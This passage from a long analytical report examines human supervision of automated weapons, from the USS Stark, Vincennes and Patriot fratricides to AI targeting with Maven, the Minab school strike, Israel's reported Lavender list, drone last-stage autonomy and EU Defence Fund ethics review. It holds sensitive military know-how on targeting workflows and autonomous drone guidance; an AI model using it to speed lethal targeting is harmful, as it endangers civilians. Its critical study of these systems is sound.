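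The experiments also left out rank. No participant had a superior who wanted more targets by the evening, or had to explain to a commander why they had overruled an expensive system. Kahn and colleagues point out that under standard procedures, staff could be instructed to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. Officers who followed such a procedure would approve wrong targets even if they had no automation bias, and training them individually would not fix the problem. The researchers suggest studying this with whole teams in a laboratory, where an experimenter could at least vary the orders people receive.

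## Accidents with supervised automatic weapons

The experiments left out danger, rank and long hours of waiting, all of which played a part in accidents that official investigators later reconstructed. In 1987 the American frigate USS Stark did not use its automatic gun against an Iraqi missile attack. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied fighters during the invasion of Iraq.

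| | USS Stark, 1987 | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Automatic gun on stand-by | A person had to approve the missiles | Largely automatic |
| What the machine reported | A fighter turning towards the ship | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Two incoming missiles |
| What the crew believed | The fighter would fly past | A fighter was diving to attack | The software |
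| Time | Under 5 minutes from the turn to the first hit | 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning to his decision | Not public |
| What was really there | An attacker | An airliner | Two allied fighters |
| Deaths | 37 | 290 | 3 |

### The gun that nobody switched on

The Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War when an Iraqi fighter hit it with two Exocet missiles. The ship carried a Phalanx, a gun designed to stop this kind of attack.

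The U.S. Navy (2018) has released a redacted version of the investigation led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp. He found that the ship had tracked the fighter continuously, but the officer in charge of the ship's weapons assumed that it would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, and the watch prepared to collect data for a routine report. Nobody was at the weapons control console. The technician who operated the Phalanx had left on personal business, and the captain was in his cabin. The second-in-command walked in about five minutes before the attack and didn't ask what was happening.

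The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes the last minutes. The weapons officer noticed the fighter's turn at 21:07. At 21:08 the crew radioed the pilot as he was firing his second missile. A lookout saw a missile coming, but nobody told the officer in charge. The Phalanx stayed in stand-by, and the ship did not fire any weapons.

The captain explained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he didn't leave the gun in automatic mode because it might then shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. That was sensible on most evenings, but a gun kept out of automatic mode needs someone at the console and a rule for when to switch it on. The rule could have been to use automatic mode whenever an armed aircraft turned towards the ship with the ship in range of the aircraft's missiles. The fighter met that condition when it turned towards the Stark at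 30 nautical miles, because the Exocet had a range of 38.

Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship before the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But automatic mode alone might not have been enough. The same newspaper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the ship did not manoeuvre into a position from which the Phalanx could fire.

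### The airliner that seemed to dive

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they didn't have to wait to be shot at. The Vincennes arrived under these rules in May 1988. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and shows them on shared displays.

On 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners share with military aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

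The flight left 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable the ship's crew had. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The ship then queried the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radio signals with a code. The identification supervisor reported a military code that intelligence officers associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

The airliner never sent that code. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen as it took off, but the equipment that queried transponders kept listening to the area around the airfield instead of following the plane. It probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground, which travelled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions.

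One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nobody removed the F-14 label. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending, although the petty officer's own display showed it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser had the same data in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

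Rogers was also dealing with the gunboats, a jammed gun and a turn so sharp that books and equipment fell to the floor. He had told his superiors that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about 10 nautical miles away because his ship had detected no radar signals from it.

Navy medical experts thought that "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack can unconsciously distort data to match their expectation, might explain the false reports. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only after the missiles had hit it and it was falling.

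Kahn and colleagues go too far in saying that in this case the crew rejected a correct identification by the Aegis combat system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft. The system had the right altitude and code, and people had to work out what these meant.

American officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this report probably did not determine the decision to fire, because an attacker can also climb and use a civilian code. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had earlier told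 the public that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but Fogarty's findings contradicted both claims.

Events on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, give some support to Fogarty's view. The ship's captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and some of his crew recognised it as an airliner. But the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, and nobody was shooting at the ship.

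All three officers concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. Crist censured the air defence adviser, but the defence secretary withdrew the censure. The American military was investigating itself, without access to the wreckage or the flight recorder, so its conclusions about blame deserve more caution than its second-by-second data.

### The fighters that looked like missiles

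Patriot batteries fire interceptor missiles from the ground, and in Iraq their task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

Patriot batteries also shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The system had classified one as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In another incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

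The board wrote that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to check every target. But Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory instead counted mistakes as a share of engagements and got 18%, or two out of eleven. Both figures are right, because when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare mistakes can make up a large share of the shots. The 18% is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to stop a shot, since by then the software has already classified the object as a target.

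To find the two wrong targets among eleven, the operators needed evidence that the software hadn't already used, and they had very little. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". According to MIT Technology Review, its computers displayed their results as icons on a screen. An icon does not show how close the software was to a different result.

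Training added to the problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

According to SpaceNews's summary, the board thought the Patriots had too much autonomy. The board specifically wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make this possible. A veto alone would have achieved little, since operators would have based their decision on the same wrong icon.

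### Whether more human control would have helped

On the Vincennes, the humans in the loop made a fatal error although the combat system had the right data. The Patriot crews failed to stop a machine's error. The Stark's crew kept the ship's gun under human control, although the machine might have done the task well by itself. "Keep a human in the loop" is therefore poor general advice.

Full automation would not have reliably prevented the accident either. An automatic mode that took altitude and transponder codes into account might not have fired on the airliner, but one that fired at any unidentified aircraft heading directly for the ship would have shot it down sooner.

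The crews of the Stark and the Vincennes both kept to the label they started with. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that an American surveillance plane had told the Stark the approaching aircraft was "unidentified, assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi". The Vincennes crew started with "assumed enemy". Neither label was based on firm evidence about the aircraft's intentions, but each affected how the crew understood later information. A label such as "unknown, not yet checked" might have been safer, although a captain with four minutes left to decide would still have to make some assumption about the aircraft.

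The revised rules of engagement may also have reduced the risk of missing an attacker while raising the risk of hitting an airliner. Only better identification reduces both risks. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision.

### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended no further change to the rules of engagement. Most of his proposals concerned identification and the way the crew worked:

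- The large shared screens should be able to show altitude, which was available only on smaller displays.
- The transponder query should follow the selected aircraft automatically.
- The captain's air defence adviser should not also have to handle radio reports.
- Missile exercises should include drones that fly like airliners and send civilian codes.
- Radio warnings should state the aircraft's transponder code and position, so that pilots know the warning is meant for them.

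The Vincennes had issued nine unsuccessful warnings, five of them on a military frequency. Crist rejected Fogarty's wording for new warnings only because the Navy's commander in the Gulf had already introduced revised wording. Crowe supported the changes to the displays and wanted them to separate crucial information from the rest.

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked for the identification system to be repaired and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army reportedly sped up work on Blue Force Tracking, a new identification system. After tests in 2004 and 2005, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, advised that evaluations of whole Patriot battalions must simulate realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A test with only enemy missiles can't measure how often a battery would shoot down friendly aircraft.

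These are mostly recommendations, which don't show how thoroughly the armed forces carried them out. The best of them would help whatever mode a weapon is in. For instance, the operator of the airfield gun should see an object's measured height and transponder reply next to the software's label, and the tests should include far more friendly aircraft than attackers.

### Autonomous boats that moved unexpectedly

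Accidents in recent American tests have involved machines that were simply moving. On 23 June 2025, off California, an autonomous boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water, according to a Reuters report by Jeans. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy ended the test early and called the Coast Guard and harbour patrol to help with the rescue.

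The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes the acceleration to "an inadvertent command" from a person. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists human error and software failures, including a communication breakdown between the boat's own systems and external autonomy software. It adds that the captain declined medical attention.

The two explanations could both be true, since a person can send the wrong command and the software can wrongly act on it while the boat is being towed. Disconnecting the engine before towing would protect the crew from both mistakes. A stop command is less dependable because it may pass through the software that has just failed.

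The following month another boat, made by Saronic, stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix its software, a BlackSea boat hit its side and vaulted over the deck. A machine that stops safely can still become an obstacle, so breakdown procedures have to cover every machine nearby. The evidence on these accidents comes largely from unnamed sources and is weaker than the Vincennes data, though Reuters also obtained videos of the collision.

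### The accidents that did not happen

Investigators usually study how a crew supervised a weapon only after an accident. If an operator notices that an apparent attacker is a friendly aircraft and stops the shot, there may be no investigation. Case reports can therefore show how supervision fails, but not how often. They could make supervision look much worse than it is, or hide how often crews avoided disaster by luck.

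According to Fogarty's report, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges between 2 June and 2 July 1988, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. None of the challenges appears to have ended in a shootdown. The count doesn't show how often a crew had first misidentified an aircraft, or who corrected the error.

Navies may already record the data needed to find out how often someone corrects a wrong label before anyone fires. The Vincennes tapes captured what many of the operators did at their consoles, second by second. Analysts could count the corrections in similar recordings from uneventful watches.

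## AI-assisted targeting and autonomous drones in recent wars

The investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had the ship's data tapes. No armed force appears to have published similar records of how its officers used AI in the recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The public evidence is mostly official statements, software demonstrations and interviews with anonymous sources, so it is weaker than the evidence on the older accidents.

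### What Maven does and who approves a target

The US military's main targeting software, Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because analysts couldn't keep up with the video its drones recorded. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the current version, drawing on public demonstrations, news reports and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the software.

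Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. In the software, a user can select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. A person has to give the order to attack.

Anthropic's Claude has been the language model in Maven. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson about her book on the project, reports that Claude speeds up the decisions made after targets are found in images, but doesn't find the targets itself. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. If so, a military lawyer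 may read a fluent argument for an attack before looking at the evidence.

Analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders traditionally all review a target before a crew launches a weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement doesn't show how thoroughly those people check each target.

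Manson reports that AI helped raise the number of targets the US military could handle from under 100 a day to about 1,000. An unnamed official told her that language models make targeting another five times faster. Her reporting is probably the best public source on Maven, since the programme's budget is classified and she conducted hundreds of interviews, according to Lawfare. But the figures she reports measure the system's output and don't show how many of the targets were correct.

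In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. It needed about 20 people, whereas the earlier cell had more than 2,000. CSIS presents this as a gain in productivity, which it is, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. If 20 people each worked 12 hours and handled 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes of staff time for each one:

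20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

With 2,000 people, the same calculation gives 24 hours per target. The exercises may not have involved 1,000 targets a day, but a force that wants both the small staff and the high output has to accept roughly the shorter time.

### Why accuracy fell in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, American soldiers used Maven to find Russian forces and passed the locations to Ukraine, calling them "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. According to Bateman and Manson, sometimes only seconds passed between an American detection and a Ukrainian response. Ukrainians formally chose what to attack, but in a few seconds they could hardly have checked the location independently.

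The software worked badly at first. Manson reports that the accuracy of some algorithms fell from about 70% to 30%, or even 10%, in Ukraine's winter. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, instead describes a drop from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It adds that Ukrainian snow and tanks with their turrets blown off also caused errors. Both accounts therefore support the finding that accuracy fell in unfamiliar conditions, but the exact figures for Ukraine are less certain.

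An image-recognition model is trained on pictures that people have labelled, perhaps 10,000 for a single algorithm. Training adjusts the model until it can separate the pictures labelled "tank" from the others, and it may use any feature that helps. If nearly all the tanks in the pictures stand on dry, pale ground, the model may come to rely on a dark shape with a sharp outline. Snow hides the outline and changes the colour of both the tank and the ground, so the model may miss a tank that a soldier, who knows what a tank is, would still recognise.

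When conditions move outside a model's operational design domain, the model will usually still give an answer, sometimes a confident one, so a user may not notice the change. American teams collected new satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and retrained the algorithms on them overnight. Of more than 1,500 algorithms, they kept about two dozen for Ukraine. Retraining can work well, but somebody first has to notice the problem and find enough new images.

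The reported figures don't make clear what "10% accuracy" means. It could mean that the software finds only 10% of the tanks, so analysts have to find the rest, as they did before. Or it could mean that only 10% of the objects the software labels as tanks are tanks, so officers who trust the labels could attack nine wrong objects for every right one.

People stop using very poor software, so it may be less dangerous than fairly good software. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), another interview with Manson, describes an early trial in Somalia in which Maven's labels flickered on and off and marked almost everything, and analysts soon stopped using them. Maven has improved since, although Military Times puts its accuracy at roughly 60%. Human analysts scored 84% in tests with the 18th Airborne Corps.

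### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

The United States attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. This works out to an average of about one every 86 seconds, but it does not measure how long officers spent on each target, because many people worked at once and had prepared some of the targets in advance.

CSIS describes the number as ten times what was possible before Maven, but Manson told Hendrix that it "doesn't have to be because of AI". Central Command has said that AI cut some work from hours or days to seconds. Manson's caution still seems right, because the number of attacks also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a country has in place.

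On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry spoke to Bloomberg anonymously and described several failures:

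- The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Builders had separated it with walls by 2017, but the main American intelligence database still listed it as military.
- An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.
- Officers put the site into Maven with its old label, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
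- Staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes, when it had previously taken hours.
- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.
- The command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had also cited unnamed sources who blamed people and old data.

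These accounts are largely compatible. Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry identified over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, but did not say that AI mislabelled the school or decided to attack it. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it. Other people then assumed that the software would catch such mistakes, although nobody appears to have given it that task. A written task description stating who checks the age of the data could have prevented this misunderstanding.

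More time to study the satellite images might not have saved the school in Minab. Targeting officials relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. They needed a recent image, and because the target was a fixed building, they had years to get one.

Named institutions have provided stronger evidence about the attack's legality than about the software. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's findings aren't binding.

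The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own inquiry into the Iran school strike. In October its officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Many newspapers have covered the findings, but most of the articles repeat Bloomberg's account, so they don't confirm it independently.

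### Lavender and the list of 37,000 people

Maven mostly helps officers find objects and places, but Lavender, the best-known Israeli system, produced a list of people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. Some officers reportedly spent around 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

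The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. It says analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

Neither side has made the list or the approval records public. The officers' accounts are detailed, but outsiders can't check them, and the denial is an official statement from an organisation with an obvious interest in the matter. Both sides agree that a person had to approve each attack, but they dispute whether the software picked out the people and how carefully anyone checked.

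*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey as saying that only around 90% of the targets were legitimate. Her figure probably comes from the same interviews, not a second measurement.

If the officers' figures are right, the number of people wrongly on the list was:

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700

This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and an attack on a correctly identified militant at home could also kill relatives and neighbours. The number also depends on who counts as a militant, since a stricter definition would make more entries wrong.

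Checking that the target is a man would catch very few of these errors if most of the people wrongly listed were men. A reviewer who approved every name would be right 90% of the time, which makes it easy to stop looking for mistakes.

The length of the list alone can't explain the short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Thirty people could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same time. An army short of trained analysts might have found this difficult, but it could also have attacked fewer people.

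Küsters and Conradie also discuss Habsora, or "the Gospel", which reportedly recommended places to bomb, including the homes of junior militants, faster than human analysts could. They argue that both Israel and the United States formally kept a human in the loop but arranged the work so that real control was unlikely. The anonymous accounts from Gaza support this fairly directly. The argument is harder to judge for Iran until the Pentagon releases its report, because nobody has said publicly how long the officers who approved the school as a target spent on that decision.

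### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, autonomy in weapons is probably most important in the last part of a drone attack. Many small attack drones send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. The link often fails near the target because the enemy jams it or the drone flies low behind trees or a hill.

Last-stage autonomy lets the drone continue. In its simplest form, it works like this:

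1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a lorry on the screen.
2. The pilot marks the lorry, and the software stores what it looks like.
3. The software finds the same shape in each new video frame and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone keeps following the lorry until it hits.

The pilot has chosen the lorry, the time and the weapon, so the drone only has to steer and counts as semi-autonomous under American policy. But nobody can stop it once it loses its link to the pilot. At 25 metres per second, a drone 500 metres away takes 20 seconds to reach the lorry. In that time the driver could get out and surrender, or a civilian car could stop beside the lorry.

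It is harder to decide what the drone should do if it also loses sight of the lorry. It could fly on to the last known position, abort the attack or look for a similar target. If it looks for another target, it has become an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive forbids this change when a semi-autonomous drone loses its link. Two drones with the same camera and explosive can therefore belong to different legal and policy categories because their software responds differently to losing the target.

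Long-range drones use another kind of autonomy, for navigation. An unnamed source quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *NYT* said that some Ukrainian drones compare the ground with stored satellite and terrain data, so jamming doesn't throw them off course. People plan the flight in advance, and the drone doesn't have to decide what to attack when it arrives. The result depends on whether the planners' information about the place is still correct, as it did with the missiles that hit the school in Minab.

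Drones that search for their own targets still seem to have serious technical limits. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He has little commercial reason to understate what such drones can do. Manson also told Bateman that fully autonomous drones require much harder technology than the drones Ukraine uses. The United States tested two experimental systems in the region, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper (unrelated to the ship gun of the same name) and armed jet skis called Whiplash. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not worked well on the American drones.

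It is unclear how common last-stage autonomy is. Manson estimated that Ukraine and Russia would each make about four million drones in 2026, but did not estimate how many could finish an attack alone. Even 1% would be 40,000 drones on each side. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said that Ukraine carried out more than 22,000 missions with ground robots in three months, according to Küsters and Conradie, but that figure doesn't show how many of the robots steered themselves.

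Neither government appears to have published rules on what a drone may attack after it loses its link to its operator, or whether it may switch to a new target. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data is being used to train targeting models in Delta, the country's command software. This shows that Ukraine wants better automatic targeting. But a model trained in Delta could recommend targets to an officer or guide a drone, and the statement doesn't establish how much the model may do without approval in either role.

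### Who chose, and who could stop it

The table compares the Minab attack, the reported use of Lavender and a Ukrainian drone whose pilot has marked a target.

| | Maven and the school in Minab | Lavender in Gaza | Drone with last-stage autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected the target | Officers, from a list that they prepared with software | Software marked people and officers approved them, according to the anonymous officers; the military denies this | The pilot |
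| How much time the person had | Several minutes for much of the work on the target list; time spent on the school unknown | Around 20 seconds in some cases, according to the officers | As long as the video link lasts |
| What they saw | Satellite images about seven years old | The system's result and a check that the target was a man, according to the officers | Live video |
| Whether they could stop the attack | Yes, before launch; not reported afterwards | Yes, before the strike | Only until the link fails |
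| Best evidence | Anonymous officials and a UN inquiry | Anonymous officers, against an official denial | General design; one named manufacturer on its limits |

Of the three systems, only the drone steers itself into a target with nobody able to intervene, yet its pilot may have the best information. The pilot sees the target seconds before the attack, while the officers who approved the school as a target relied on pictures from about 2019. The reported failures with Maven and Lavender happened before anyone fired, at a stage that rules on autonomous weapons don't cover.

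This comparison slightly favors the drone, since it assumes clear video and a pilot who marks the right object. Video from a small drone can be poor, and pilots under fire make mistakes. A drone that searches for its own target would do worse on all four questions, because the person would choose only an area and a type of target and would not see what the drone found.

### Whether AI support can reduce civilian harm

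Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can protect civilians by helping officers use more of the information they already have. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, as saying that his analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Software that reversed these proportions would give them far more time to check whether a building is really a barracks. In Somalia, one of Maven's algorithms spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and a system that can do this could also find civilians near a target.

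The time that AI saves helps civilians only if officers use it to check targets rather than to attack more of them. Suppose an army attacks 100 targets a day and 10% are wrong, so it makes ten mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate to 5% but the army attacks 1,000 targets a day, it makes 50 mistakes. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep the number at ten. A tenfold increase in attacks might save lives by shortening a war, but this is speculative, and the war with Iran continued after 1,000 targets were attacked on the first day.

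Küsters and Conradie find no evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian casualties and think the available evidence suggests the opposite. They are right that nobody has demonstrated a benefit, but the death toll in Gaza can't show how much harm AI caused. Commanders there also decided how many civilian deaths to accept in an attack, and they could have made the same decisions with paper target lists.

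The most convincing proposal is a narrower one, in which software compares each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that this could be done, NDTV reported. The school in Minab had a website and used social media, so even a simple check might have identified the school. This kind of tool can only delay an attack or send it back for review, so officers lose some time if it wrongly flags a real barracks. A tool that adds targets to a list can get children killed if it wrongly includes a school.

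After the attack, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. Central Command staff had expected Maven to do this before it could. Now that it can, they have more reason to skip their own checks, so the command needs to measure how many outdated records the function misses.

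## Whether the European position changes what is built and bought

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the best place to look for a change in what is built and bought, because its exclusion of some autonomous weapons is binding and companies must answer questions about their designs before they receive money. If the exclusion matters, the European Commission should at some point have refused a project or made a company redesign one. There appears to be no public record of either, but the Commission keeps much of the process confidential, so an example could exist.

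### How the Commission checks a project

A proposal has to pass an eligibility check and an ethics review. A weapon that falls under the exclusion is ineligible for a grant, however well the proposal scores. The ethics review covers many more subjects and can lead to conditions or a refusal.

According to Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, the review starts with a self-assessment by applicants, which covers topics ranging from stem cells and personal data to AI. For a weapon, they must state which functions will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. For software that supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep "meaningful control over the most important aspects of the decision-making process". The self-assessment therefore covers decision-support systems, which the exclusion does not, but for these it requires only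 the applicants' own explanation.

If the applicants report no ethical issue, someone else checks whether they missed one. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (2021) gives this job to ethics experts. In practice the Commission's own project officers did it in the first three rounds, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). After that, the review works like this:

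1. If a proposal has a confirmed issue and is on the funding list or the reserve list, outside experts screen it.
2. They can clear it, clear it with conditions, or withhold clearance.
3. A proposal without clearance is not yet rejected. It goes to a longer ethics assessment.
4. The Commission writes any conditions into the grant agreement.

The drone with two settings normally needs an operator's approval for each target but can attack without it if the link fails. The applicants should list target selection after a lost link as an autonomous function. The experts could then make the grant conditional on removing the setting that allows attacks without approval. They could also accept a sentence explaining that an officer chooses the setting before launch, which would change the paperwork but not the design.

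### Whether anyone was refused

In the rounds from 2021 to 2023, 142 proposals went through ethics screening and six (4%) moved on to an assessment. The European Commission doesn't say in its account of the review what those six proposals were or what happened to them. They may have had nothing to do with weapons, since concerns about personal data or medical research can also lead to an assessment.

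The Commission funded 162 projects from the same rounds. Since it screened only 142 proposals, including some from the reserve list, at least 20 funded projects seem to have had no full screening. Some could be harmless, such as work on batteries. But screening depends on the applicants or an official noticing a problem.

If the Commission refused a proposal under the exclusion itself, it would count that proposal as ineligible. The share of proposals it found ineligible or incomplete fell from 15% in 2021 to 10% in 2023. These percentages combine every reason, including missing documents, so they don't show whether any proposal was refused for involving an autonomous weapon. The Commission now tells applicants why they were ineligible, but only privately.

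The 2024 round is no clearer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision establishing the list of proposals selected for funding* (2025) awards grants to 60 of 295 proposals and puts another 23 on a reserve list. Those 23 met all the criteria and went unfunded only because the money ran out. The decision gives no individual reasons why the other 212 were not selected.

In May 2024 the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a campaign group, asked for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects funded in the first two rounds. A month later it appealed for three documents that the Commission had identified but not released, according to the correspondence in ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. ENAAT's *The European Defence Fund* (2025), written with the Centre Delàs, a Spanish peace research centre, dismisses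 the self-assessments as a box-ticking exercise and notes that the Commission excluded no company in the 2021 round. Both groups oppose the arms trade and looked closely at only six projects, as ENAAT's *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects* explains, but their complaint about secrecy is easy to confirm from the Commission's own publications.

### Who checks the checkers

The experts who review the ethics of a project also declare their own conflicts of interest, and the Commission does not publish their names. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* of December 2024 criticises this arrangement. The Commission relied largely on experts' own declarations and did not systematically ask about shares or family ties, so it could have missed an expert's shares in an applicant's parent company.

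The European Ombudsman did not find that anyone had approved a weapon improperly. Investigators inspected nine records of declared conflicts of interest, and in every case the Commission had removed the expert from the proposal. There is a reason for the secrecy, since foreign intelligence services would like to know who reads Europe's weapons proposals. But it also prevents outsiders from judging the experts or their decisions.

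Monitoring after the grant is awarded may matter more. In 2021 the European Commission told Parliament that it would reject ethically unacceptable projects and monitor funded ones, according to a reply republished by IEU Monitoring. It has since acknowledged that it accepted security arrangements that do not give it automatic access to a project's documents and results. Its project officers called this a considerable challenge. If a grant agreement requires a drone to abort when its link fails, the official responsible for the grant may not be able to read the test report that shows whether it does.

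### Before and after the exclusion

The best test would compare similar projects with and without the rule, and the EU has unintentionally made such a comparison possible. The EDF's smaller precursor, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP), had a budget of €500 million. EUobserver reported that the Parliament wanted to bar fully autonomous weapons from that programme too, but dropped the demand at the request of the Council, which represents the governments. The Commission confirmed in a written answer to the Parliament that the EDIDP's rules did not provide for an ethics review, although evaluators checked that proposals respected the law of armed conflict.

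Some companies have worked under both sets of rules. The Estonian firm Milrem led iMUGS, an EDIDP project on unmanned ground vehicles, and now leads iMUGS2, for which the EDF is providing almost €50 million. If the Commission published what each project required of the operator, and what the vehicles do when they lose contact, readers could see whether anything changed when the exclusion took effect. The award decision lists only the project's name, leader, country and cost.

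Even that comparison would have limits, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began during the first project and armies have learned a great deal about jamming since then. A vehicle that became more independent after 2022 might have become even more so without the exclusion.

### Strike drones, combat aircraft and the Dutch army

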